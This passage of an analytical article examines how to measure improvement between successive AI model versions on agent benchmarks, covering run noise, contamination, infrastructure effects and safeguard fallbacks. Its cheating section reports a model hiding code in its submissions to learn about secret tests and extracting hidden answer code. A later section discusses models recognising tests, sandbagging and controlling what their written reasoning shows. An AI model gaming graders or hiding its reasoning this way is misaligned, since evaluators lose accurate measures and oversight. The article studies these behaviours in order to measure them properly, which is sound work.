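| MiMo V2 Pro to V2.5 Pro | 0.37 | 0.45 | +0.08 | 0.152 | 0.021 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 | 0.40 | 0.46 | +0.06 | 0.189 | 0.026 | 2.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 to M2.7 | 0.24 | 0.27 | +0.03 | 0.152 | 0.021 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus to 3.6 Plus | 0.37 | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.158 | 0.022 | −4.7 |

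The figures in the last two columns are approximations that Xu and colleagues don't report. They suggest that run noise is unlikely to explain MiMo's gain or Qwen's loss. Kimi's gain is probably more than noise, though the standard error doesn't account for the change of host between K2.5 and K2.6. MiniMax's gain could easily be due to chance.

The approximation also understates the standard error when a model is steady on some tasks and erratic on others, because it uses a plain average of the spreads, while the correct formula averages their squares. MiniMax M2.7's three runs were nearly identical on several tasks, but on one puzzle its best run scored 0.92 and its average was 0.31, so the other two scored about zero. Its published average and best scores on each task imply that s is at least 0.195, which lowers its gain to about 1.1 standard errors. If the same correction applied to the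 other pairs, MiMo's gain and Qwen's loss would still be around three standard errors or more, and Kimi's gain would fall just below two.

With s at 0.152, six runs per task would reduce MiniMax's standard error to about 0.015, half of the measured gain. But if the true gain were exactly 0.03, the measured gain would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Raising the chance of reaching two standard errors to 80 percent would take about 12 runs per task, or 19 with the corrected spread.

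All of this concerns run uncertainty. Task uncertainty can't be calculated without the older models' task-by-task scores, but the comparison of Opus and Gemini suggests how large it might be. If the differences on single tasks varied as much between two generations of a model as they did between Opus and Gemini, the standard error would be 0.042. Kimi's gain would then be 1.4 standard errors and MiMo's 1.9. Two versions from one developer probably resemble each other more than Opus and Gemini do, but this is a guess until somebody publishes the scores.

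#### Gains by category

The averages also hide different patterns. This table gives each pair's change by category, with the approximate run standard error in parentheses.

| Category | Tasks | MiMo | Kimi | MiniMax | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System optimisation | 15 | +0.05 (0.03) | +0.15 (0.04) | +0.03 (0.03) | −0.10 (0.03) |
| Puzzles | 10 | +0.19 (0.04) | +0.03 (0.05) | −0.01 (0.04) | −0.11 (0.04) |
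| Model development | 7 | +0.12 (0.05) | −0.04 (0.06) | +0.06 (0.05) | −0.03 (0.05) |
| CUDA | 4 | −0.09 (0.06) | −0.03 (0.08) | +0.05 (0.06) | −0.25 (0.06) |

Kimi's rise of 0.15 in system optimisation (speeding up low-level software) is nearly four standard errors. Its falls in model development and CUDA are each less than one standard error, so they are no evidence that K2.6 got worse at either. MiMo's fall of 0.09 over four CUDA tasks is only about 1.5 standard errors, although Xu and colleagues remark that it did worse on CUDA while improving elsewhere.

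If no model had changed and the 16 comparisons were independent, there would still be a 56 percent chance of at least one difference larger than two standard errors. Six of the 16 differences here are that large, which is far more than chance would produce, but a reader who picked out one borderline cell could easily mistake chance variation for a real difference.

#### Inconsistencies in the paper

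Some published numbers are inconsistent. In discussing generations, Xu and colleagues write that Qwen 3.6 Plus kept a strong score of 0.88 in model development while its other scores fell to zero or near it. Their main table gives 0.39 for model development, 0.26 for puzzles, 0.29 for system optimisation and zero only for CUDA. The seven model-development scores in the task-by-task table average 0.39, so 0.88 is almost certainly the mistake. If 0.39 is correct, Qwen improved nowhere, whereas 0.88 would mean that it had specialised in model development.

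The same discussion ranks MiniMax's improvement ahead of Kimi's, although the main table shows the reverse. Every leading model's average is also 0.06 to 0.11 higher in the stability table than on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averages 0.77 in the stability table and 0.68 on the leaderboard. Xu and colleagues may have written their appendix from an earlier set of scores. The leaderboard is the safer source because it agrees with the task-by-task table. The spreads used above are somewhat uncertain because they come from the stability table.

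### Why Best@3 favours erratic models

Best@3, the best score from three runs, rewards variation as well as skill. Suppose one model scores 0.5 on every run, and another is equally likely to score 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Both average 0.5, but the first model's Best@3 is 0.5 and the second's is 0.70 on average, because at least one of its three runs scores 0.8 in 19 cases out of 27.

If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is expected to exceed the average by about 0.85 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the gap between Best@3 and Avg@3 grew with the spread of a model's scores (a correlation of 0.84). The gap is 0.14 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores vary much less.

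MiniMax's gain is 0.03 by average score but 0.07 by Best@3, which puts it level with MiMo's. The larger gain may partly reflect better peak performance, but part of it probably comes from scores that vary more between runs, because the gap between MiniMax's best and average scores grew from 0.12 to 0.16.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models on the same 36 tasks, three times each. The strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart on average score across the three runs (Avg@3), but only 0.122 apart on best score (Best@3). So weaker models could often reach a competitive solution but did so less regularly. Best@3 is a sensible measure for someone who can run an agent several times and check which result is best, as is often possible when the goal is faster code, but a bad one for a customer who runs the agent once.

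A model that appears in two studies is a useful check on whether their scores can be compared. Li and colleagues got 0.74 for Claude Opus 4.7, and Xu and colleagues got 0.68 for Opus 4.6, an apparent gain of 0.06. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears in both studies, went from 0.50 to 0.65 without any change of version, perhaps because Li and colleagues ran all their models in Claude Code and told them to keep a journal of their experiments. Their result for Opus 4.7 therefore can't be used to extend AutoLab's generation pairs.

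### Whether newer releases are more reliable

A new version can raise its average by solving new tasks occasionally or by solving old ones every time. Two measures help to separate these. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

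pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of ten has a pass@3 of 83 percent and a pass^3 of 3 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, in the harness used for its training, DeepSWE-Preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks per attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts and 15.5 percent all five times.

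Measuring pass^k requires repeated runs of each task, because it can't be calculated from the average success rate. GPT-4o solved 61 percent of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. If it had the same 61 percent chance of solving every task, it would solve only 2 percent of them eight times in a row. It actually did so for 25 percent, so its successes were concentrated on tasks that it solved reliably.

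There is still little evidence on whether reliability improves from release to release. In McFadyen and colleagues' regressions, newer models succeeded more often on tasks they had unlocked, on five of six benchmarks. AutoLab's results show no sign of a general improvement. The gap between Best@3 and Avg@3 hardly changed for MiMo, Kimi or Qwen, and it widened for MiniMax. That gap is only a rough proxy for spread, and publishing the older models' spreads would give better evidence.

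Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. They ran each model three times on each task in each of two harnesses. The models ranked differently on capability than on reliability, and some moved several places between medium and very long tasks. The researchers didn't compare successive releases, but their results suggest that a newer model's higher average doesn't prove it is more consistent.

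Khanal and colleagues also compared how much success rates vary from task to task on long tasks and on short ones. For the strongest models, the variance was at least 2.37 times as large on long tasks, and for the middle group it was at most 1.26 times as large. They interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability rather than instability. A model that fails nearly every long task has almost no variation to measure, so its ratio is low. Similarly, if a model never solved a task before an upgrade and solves it half the time afterward, the new version is less consistent on that task but clearly better.

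### Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash

AutoLab's Qwen pair is a fairly convincing case of a newer model doing worse on a benchmark. A second possible case is in *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which tested three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash. The benchmark has 120 sequences of five linked assignments from professional work, such as reviewing a chip design and then fixing the faults the review found. An agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next, and any assignment it doesn't reach counts as failed.

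In the first trial, the agent could submit its work once per level. In the second, it got feedback on a failed submission and could revise its work once. All three versions used the same harness, Hermes-Agent.

| Model | Levels passed, trial 1 | Full sequences, trial 1 | Tokens, trial 1 | Levels passed, trial 2 | Full sequences, trial 2 | Tokens, trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.00% | 6 | 389 million | 23.50% | 9 | 603 million |
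| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.33% | 10 | 486 million | 33.67% | 19 | 902 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.17% | 4 | 796 million | 30.67% | 14 | 1,741 million |

Gemini 3.8 passed fewer levels than 3.7 in both trials and used 64 percent more tokens in the first and nearly twice as many in the second. Zhao and colleagues conclude that performance doesn't improve consistently from one version to the next. They don't call the result a regression, and their design couldn't establish one.

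In the first trial the score dropped by 25 levels out of 600, or 4.2 points. Treating the levels as 600 independent tests gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, but they aren't independent, because a version that fails the first level of a sequence also fails the other four. If the 120 sequences are the unit instead, the published pass rates give a standard error of about 3.8 points before pairing. Pairing the two versions' results by sequence would reduce this, by an amount that depends on how closely they agree. If the correlation were 0.5, the standard error would be 2.7 points and the drop would be about 1.6 standard errors. On the same assumption, the second trial's drop of 3.0 points would be a little under one standard error.

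Even these figures are probably too generous. Each model worked through all 120 sequences in one fixed order, and the harness kept its notes and saved procedures throughout, so a bad lesson saved early could affect everything that followed. Each trial is therefore one long run per model, and we can't calculate from a single run how much the next one would have differed.

This variation may not be negligible. Gemini 3.6 passed the first level in 60 sequences when it had one submission and in 58 when it had two. A second chance can't by itself make an agent pass fewer first levels, so the drop must come from ordinary variation or from something in the accumulated notes.

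The second trial used different rules, so it isn't a repeat of the first, but 3.7 beat 3.8 in both, which is some evidence that the difference is real. The second trial provides stronger evidence that 3.7 improved on 3.6, which it beat by 10.2 points, more than two standard errors even without pairing. Overall, the results make it unlikely that 3.8 is much better than 3.7 in this harness, but they don't show whether it is worse.

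Repeating the whole stream several times for each version, with the sequences in a different order each time, would give better evidence of whether their scores really differ. In the first trial, one stream cost $216 with Gemini 3.7 and $269 with 3.8, so five of each would cost about $2,400. A buyer who uses Hermes-Agent may not need to wait for those runs, because the newer model's higher token use is much clearer than any change in its score.

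### Infrastructure noise

Repeating runs averages out the effects of test conditions only if those conditions vary between runs. If the new version always ran on a machine with more memory than the old one, the false gain from the extra memory would remain even after a thousand runs.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how large such effects can be. Anthropic's engineers ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the computing resources, using six set-ups. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, and the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than in the strictest set-up (p < 0.01).

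As resources rose to three times the recommended amount, the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent, but scores stayed within noise because most of those tasks would have failed anyway. With still more resources, the model began to solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. Success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. A memory limit therefore affects which strategies work, as well as how often a run crashes.

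A memory limit can affect the measured gain between two generations even when both run on identical machines. On one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which uses up all the memory under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. If a new version has switched from one approach to the other, its gain will depend on the limit. Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction in several of its models but varied in size, and a difference in size between two versions would shift the measured gain.

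The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten runs each. Anthropic's engineers also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but they didn't measure this formally. They advise scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. The 3-point figure is a rule of thumb from a few experiments, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from variation between runs and tasks.

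AutoLab has a similar problem because many of its scores depend on how fast a program runs. On the attention kernel task, a machine that is 10 percent slower lowers the score by about 0.02. On a Rust data-compaction task, where the expert's program is only 2.4 times faster than the baseline, the same slowdown lowers the score by about 0.05, which is more than MiniMax's entire gain from one generation to the next. Xu and colleagues ran the tasks that don't need a GPU on a single workstation and rejected tasks with unstable timings, which should keep this effect small.

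Anthropic recommends calibrating a benchmark by setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit. The two should be far enough apart to prevent needless crashes but close enough that scores at each differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources met both conditions. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used the same method for version 4.0 and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. A study comparing two models can also count infrastructure errors separately for each. If the old model lost 5 percent of its runs to crashes and the new one lost 1 percent, up to 4 points of the gain may come from the difference in crashes rather than from the models.

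## Checking that both versions took the same test

Giving two versions identical tasks, the same harness and the same budget doesn't guarantee that they take the same test. The newer version's training data may have included the answers, or it may have found a way to pass the grader without solving the task. A safety filter may also have sent some of its questions to another model. Repeating the runs doesn't correct for these differences, just as it doesn't correct for unequal machines.

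### Contamination

Contamination means that a model trained on a benchmark's tasks or answers. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data roughly ends. If a benchmark appears between the older model's cutoff and the newer one's, only the newer model can have trained on it, and the measured gain between generations comes out too high. A benchmark that predates both cutoffs can cause the same bias, because people keep copying and discussing its tasks, so the newer model's training data may include them more often.

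SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software bugs that several of the studies above relied on, is especially exposed because its tasks come from 12 public Python projects, where anyone can read the original fixes. OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, when it published an audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

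The auditors took the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a detail that the task description didn't specify. One set of tests, for example, imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, as in a task that describes one bug while its tests cover three. The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

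That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A faulty test doesn't bias the comparison if both versions fail it. But a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function's name, so it can pass where an equally skilled model can't. If passing those 82 problems requires having seen the fixes, a model that hasn't seen them can score at most 83.6 percent. A newer version that scores well above that has probably seen some of the fixes, or guessed unusually well.

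OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole field improved over the six months. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software.

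To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and Gemini once needed only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that all three models had been exposed to some of the tasks. But OpenAI tested only one model per developer, so the audit can't show whether exposure grew from one version to the next.

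Researchers could question both versions of a pair in the same way, then compare the generation gain on tasks that only the newer version can recite with the gain on tasks that neither can. A much larger gain on the recited tasks would be a warning sign of contamination, but a small difference wouldn't rule it out, because a model can benefit from training data that it can't repeat word for word.

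OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It found some contamination there too, but less, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. This may partly explain why newer models unlocked barely more SWE-bench Pro problems than older ones in the AI Security Institute's experiment. All six models unlocked 71 of the 100 problems, so if the sample had the same share of broken tasks as the full benchmark, newer models had almost nothing left to unlock. Broken tasks can therefore distort a comparison too, by hiding a real gain rather than creating a false one as contamination can.

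### Fresh tasks and private tasks

One remedy is to use tasks that didn't exist when either model was trained. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict outcomes that came after a cutoff date, such as which new papers other researchers would cite most. In one kind of task, the agent predicted which of four tiers a conference paper had reached, from "Findings" up to "Best". It worked offline, with records of earlier papers and a limit of 50 messages. The test had 122 papers from 2025 and, for comparison, 197 from 2021 to 2024, whose results the models could have seen in training.

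The study included 11 models. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for three pairs of versions.

| Pair | Papers from 2021–2024, older to newer model | Papers from 2025, older to newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 16.8 to 3.5 | 32.0 to 28.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro | 26.4 to 21.8 | 33.6 to 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash | 47.2 to 0.0 | 29.5 to 0.0 |

Only three of the 11 models did better on the older papers, while seven did better on the papers from 2025. If exposure had driven the scores, most models would have done better on the older papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the older model in its pair, had the largest drop on the newer papers, at 17.7 points. That drop may not come from exposure, because a model that nearly always answers "Findings" will score higher on whichever set contains more Findings papers.

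The newer version did worse in all six comparisons, but this is poor evidence that it was a worse judge of papers. Random guessing among four tiers would get 25 percent right, so scores near zero probably mean that many runs ended without a usable answer. Ye, Chen and colleagues examined 1,759 runs from across the benchmark and found that 504 had hit the message limit, often after the agent had been repeating steps without making progress.

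The study used a cutoff date of January 2025 for most models, but the researchers moved it to 1 September for GPT-5.2, whose knowledge runs to 31 August 2025. Two of the three conferences had announced their 2025 awards by then. If GPT-5.2 answered the same 122 questions as the other models, it may have trained on some of the answers. If it answered only questions about later papers, it took a different test from GPT-5.1. Its score of 28.7 percent matches 35 right answers out of 122, which suggests it answered the same questions.

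Ye, Chen and colleagues point out that the two sets of papers may also differ in difficulty and composition. In any comparison between old and new tasks, a drop in a model's score could therefore mean that it had seen the old tasks or that the new ones are harder.

The older model in a pair can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose researchers have one set of tasks published between the two cutoffs and another published after both. The older model can't have trained on either set, so any change in its score reflects difficulty. The estimated effect of exposure is

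E = [Y(new, between) − Y(new, after)] − [Y(old, between) − Y(old, after)]

where each Y is an average over the tasks in that set. If the newer model scores 60 percent on the tasks from between the cutoffs and 42 percent on the later ones, it has lost 18 points. If the older model scores 40 and 30, it has lost 10 points, though it had seen neither set. That leaves 8 points that exposure might explain, and the generation gain is 20 points on the first set and 12 on the second.

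This calculation assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which often isn't true. If the later tasks are so hard that both models score close to zero, the gain will almost disappear even without any contamination. It is better to match the two sets before testing, for example by how long the tasks take human experts, and then to check that the older model scores about the same on both. A new batch can easily differ from the old one by accident. METR (2026) thinks this probably happened when it enlarged its test suite in January 2026.

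Keeping tasks private is another remedy, and a benchmark with both public and private tasks allows a check on contamination. About 15 percent of METR's roughly 230 tasks are public. In a review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated each model's time horizon without them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model is expected to complete half the time. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.5's horizon also changed by no more than 10 percent, the ratio of Opus 4.6's horizon to Opus 4.5's would shrink by between 33 and 45 percent.

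Contamination probably doesn't explain this pattern, although it could produce it. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, five tasks on improving machine-learning code. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100, 100, 86 and 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks. All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so leaving out the public tasks also removed a kind of work at which the newer version was much better. The public and private sets differ in content as well as in exposure, and comparisons of old and new tasks have the same problem.

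### Cheating

METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. A newer model may find loopholes that its predecessor missed. If nobody notices, researchers will mistake the newer model's higher score for greater skill at the task.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends greatly on how it scores runs in which Sol cheated. The last column compares each estimate with the 214 minutes METR published for GPT-5 in January.

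| Treatment of Sol's cheating | Sol's time horizon | 95 percent interval | Multiple of GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 3 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 20 |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 75 |

METR doesn't consider any of the three values for Sol a robust measurement. The figure for GPT-5 also predates a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20 percent, the multiples would be about 4, 25 and 95.

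Only the multiple of 3 is likely to treat both models alike. METR normally counts cheating as failure, so the GPT-5 figure presumably follows that rule. If so, the multiples of 20 and 75 apply a more generous rule to Sol than to GPT-5. Using them to measure the improvement from GPT-5 to Sol would require rescoring GPT-5's runs in the same way. Rescoring would matter only if GPT-5 cheated, but it could then change the multiples a lot.

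An invented example shows how the rule can create or remove a gain. Each model makes 100 runs.

| | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 50 | 50 | |
| Successes by cheating | 2 | 20 | |
| Failures | 48 | 30 | |
| Score, cheating as failure | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Score, cheating left out | 51% | 62.5% | 11.5 |
| Score, cheating as success | 52% | 70% | 18 |

None of the three rules measures how often the new model could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of those 20, and counting it as success assumes that the model could have solved them all. Leaving the runs out changes which tasks are in the test. If a model cheats mostly on hard tasks, the remaining ones are easier. When METR discarded Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why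 the interval is so wide.

METR's own view is that Sol's abilities in software and research work are not far beyond those of the best existing models. It bases this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, rather than on any of the three numbers. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions because of their review.)

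The best remedy is to close the loophole and run both versions again, since this measures what each can do without it. If that costs too much, a study should report the gain under all three rules. Here the gains are 0, 11.5 and 18 points, which shows readers that the result depends on how cheating is counted.

The search for cheating must be equally thorough for both versions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a process in which language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then check them. If a team searches only the newer model's runs because it has heard that this model cheats, it will count the older model's cheating as success and underestimate the gain. METR also believes that the wording of the harness's prompts and of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to give both versions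 the same instructions.

Reading a few transcripts isn't enough to rule out a problem. If a version cheats in 5 percent of its runs, a reader who checks 20 at random has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one case, and one who checks 60 has a 95 percent chance. It makes sense to start with the tasks that only one version solved, because those produce the measured gain, and then to read a random sample from each version.

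### Refusals and fallback

Safeguards can make a newer model look worse than it is. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, has filters that screen each request for topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and several organisations that tested it handled these safeguards differently. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, testers using the API got a refusal when a filter flagged their request, unless they had switched on a fallback that sent it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own applications, including the Claude Code harness, the fallback was automatic. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a researcher who read only the answers could have tested a mixture of two models without knowing it.

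The effect on a generation gain depends on how researchers score the flagged tasks. Let f be the share of tasks that the filters flag, and let Gₐ be the gain on the tasks that the newer model answers itself. If the fallback is the older model in the pair, that model is compared with itself on the flagged tasks, so their expected gain is zero:

Gain with fallback = (1 − f) × Gₐ

If refusals count as failures, the newer model also loses whatever the older model scores on those tasks, written here as Yᵣ:

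Gain with refusals as failures = (1 − f) × Gₐ − f × Yᵣ

Suppose the filters flag 20 percent of tasks, the newer model scores 10 points higher than the older one on the rest, and the older model scores 50 percent on the flagged tasks. The newer model's measured gain is 8 points if flagged tasks fall back to the older model, but −2 points if refusals count as failures, even though the newer model is better on the tasks it is allowed to answer.

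Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards intervene in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, but benchmarks can contain far more of the topics that trigger them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index went to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, and that the evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, reported refusals on about 35 percent of its tasks.

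Vals AI, a testing company, published scores with and without the fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. Its rank fell from second to 94th. The filters must have blocked at least about 38 percent of the questions to lower the score that much. But the same change lowered the score on the company's overall index only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, so an average can hide a large effect in a single subject.

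On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The 7-point lead is the best available estimate of how much better Fable 5 is at tasks like those it completed alone. It doesn't extend to the biology and security tasks that the filters removed, where the gain could be larger or smaller.

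#### One model with two sets of safeguards

A direct way to measure the effect of safeguards is to test the same model with and without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of one model with identical weights (learned parameters). Fable 5.1 is for general use. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. If both attempt the same tasks in the same harness with the same budget, any difference beyond chance must come from the safeguards and the fallback.

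Few outsiders can run this experiment, because most can't get access to the Mythos configuration. Mythos 5, the counterpart of Fable 5, had no independent evaluations for that reason, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. When Anthropic tested the 5.1 models, it chose one configuration or the other depending on the purpose of the evaluation, and noted which it had used. That is reasonable for describing a product or its risks, but measuring how much the safeguards reduce performance requires running both configurations.

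Readers should check those notes before comparing releases. The difference between Fable 5's score and Mythos 5.1's would reflect both a newer generation and different safeguards. Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 is better, but Anthropic changed the filters between them. Fable 5.1's filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, and they allow users to look for security flaws in source code. Some of Fable 5.1's improvement on a security benchmark could therefore come from filters that let it answer more questions. Comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5.1 would have the opposite bias, because Fable 5.1's filters are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 avoids most of these problems.

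Someone choosing a model for everyday use should prefer the score with safeguards and fallback on, since that is the service they will get. Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, which can make this score out of date even without a new release, so the report should include the date of the runs. A researcher studying capability needs the Mythos score, or at least the results on tasks where no safeguard was triggered.

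### Recognising a test

A model may also work out that it is being tested. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the "edit_only" task included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior," although nothing in the task showed it those tests. Its guess that they existed may have encouraged it to add the parameter it remembered.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. This observation covers only one finished model, so it can't show that recognition of tests increased between GPT-5 and Sol, or that training caused it. Training could plausibly increase it, because developers reward models for success on large numbers of automatically graded tasks, and a model that anticipates the grader may earn more reward. To show this, a developer would have to give the same tasks to a series of checkpoints and count how often each one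 mentions being tested.

Even that count would be hard to interpret, since a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. If a newer version mentions tests less often, it may recognise them less often or only write about them less. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. METR credits OpenAI for avoiding training against the content of the model's reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

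A model that recognises a test might check its work more carefully and score higher than it would in ordinary use. It might also look for the hidden tests and cheat, or underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no instances of sandbagging in Mythos 5.1. Recognition may also have no effect on scores, even if two versions differ greatly in how often they recognise a test.

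Researchers could settle this for a given pair by preparing two forms of each task, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a folder named "benchmark", and one that looks like ordinary work. Both versions would attempt both forms. If the generation gain is the same in each, these signs don't explain it. If the gain is much larger when the signs are present, the newer version's advantage may not carry over to real use. The two forms must be equally difficult, since a folder name can also reveal something useful about the answer.

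### An audit for a pair of versions

| Check | What to do for both versions | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs | Record each model's knowledge cutoff and the date each task became public | The gain is larger on tasks that only the newer model could have seen, even after matching for difficulty |
| Transcripts | Read equal numbers from each version, with the model names hidden | One version more often recalls a published fix, exploits a loophole or mentions a test |
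| Cheating | Score it as failure, as success and left out, using the same search for each version | The gain depends heavily on the rule |
| Refusals | Count refusals and fallbacks separately from wrong answers, and record which model answered | The filters flag many more of one version's tasks |

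## From pairs of versions to a rate of progress

To turn generation gains into a rate of progress, researchers add the gains across a developer's successive versions and divide by the time between the first release and the last. If three successive gains are 4, 6 and 5 points and the releases span 18 months, the rate is 10 points a year. This works only if a point means the same thing at every step and every model took the same test under the same protocol, and over several years neither is usually true.

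### Why percentage points are a poor unit

Going from 50 to 60 percent cuts a model's failures by a fifth, from 50 tasks in 100 to 40. Going from 90 to 95 percent cuts them in half but adds only half as many points. A developer whose models improved steadily would therefore seem to slow down as their scores approached 100 percent.

The log-odds scale corrects for some of this. It takes the chance of success, p, divides it by the chance of failure and takes the natural logarithm:

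log-odds(p) = ln[ p / (1 − p) ]

On this scale, 50 percent is 0, 60 percent is 0.41, 90 percent is 2.20 and 95 percent is 2.94. A rise from 50 to 60 percent is therefore a gain of 0.41, and a rise from 90 to 95 percent is a gain of 0.75.

Log-odds don't help much when a benchmark is far too hard or far too easy. If it is too hard, weaker models all score close to zero and the differences between them disappear, which is called a floor effect. ARC-AGI-3 is an example. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, describes it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a test of whether an agent can explore an unfamiliar environment, work out how it behaves, choose a goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50 percent and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released less than six months later, at 30.16 percent. If we treat the scores as success rates, the gain is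 4.5 in log-odds, about as large as going from 10 to 90 percent.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader scale explained below, the same two models are 6.6 points apart. That is almost exactly what the industry's recent trend would predict for that interval, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the ARC-AGI-3 scores that Anthropic's models suddenly began improving many times faster. Earlier models may have been getting better at the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests without scoring any points for it, or Opus 5 may have improved unusually fast at this kind of task. Scores for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which Anthropic released between the two, would help show whether the rise was sudden.

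Log-odds also magnify small differences near 0 percent. A rise from 0.25 to 0.50 percent could come from one lucky run, but it raises the log-odds by about 0.7, more than a rise from 50 to 60 percent does.

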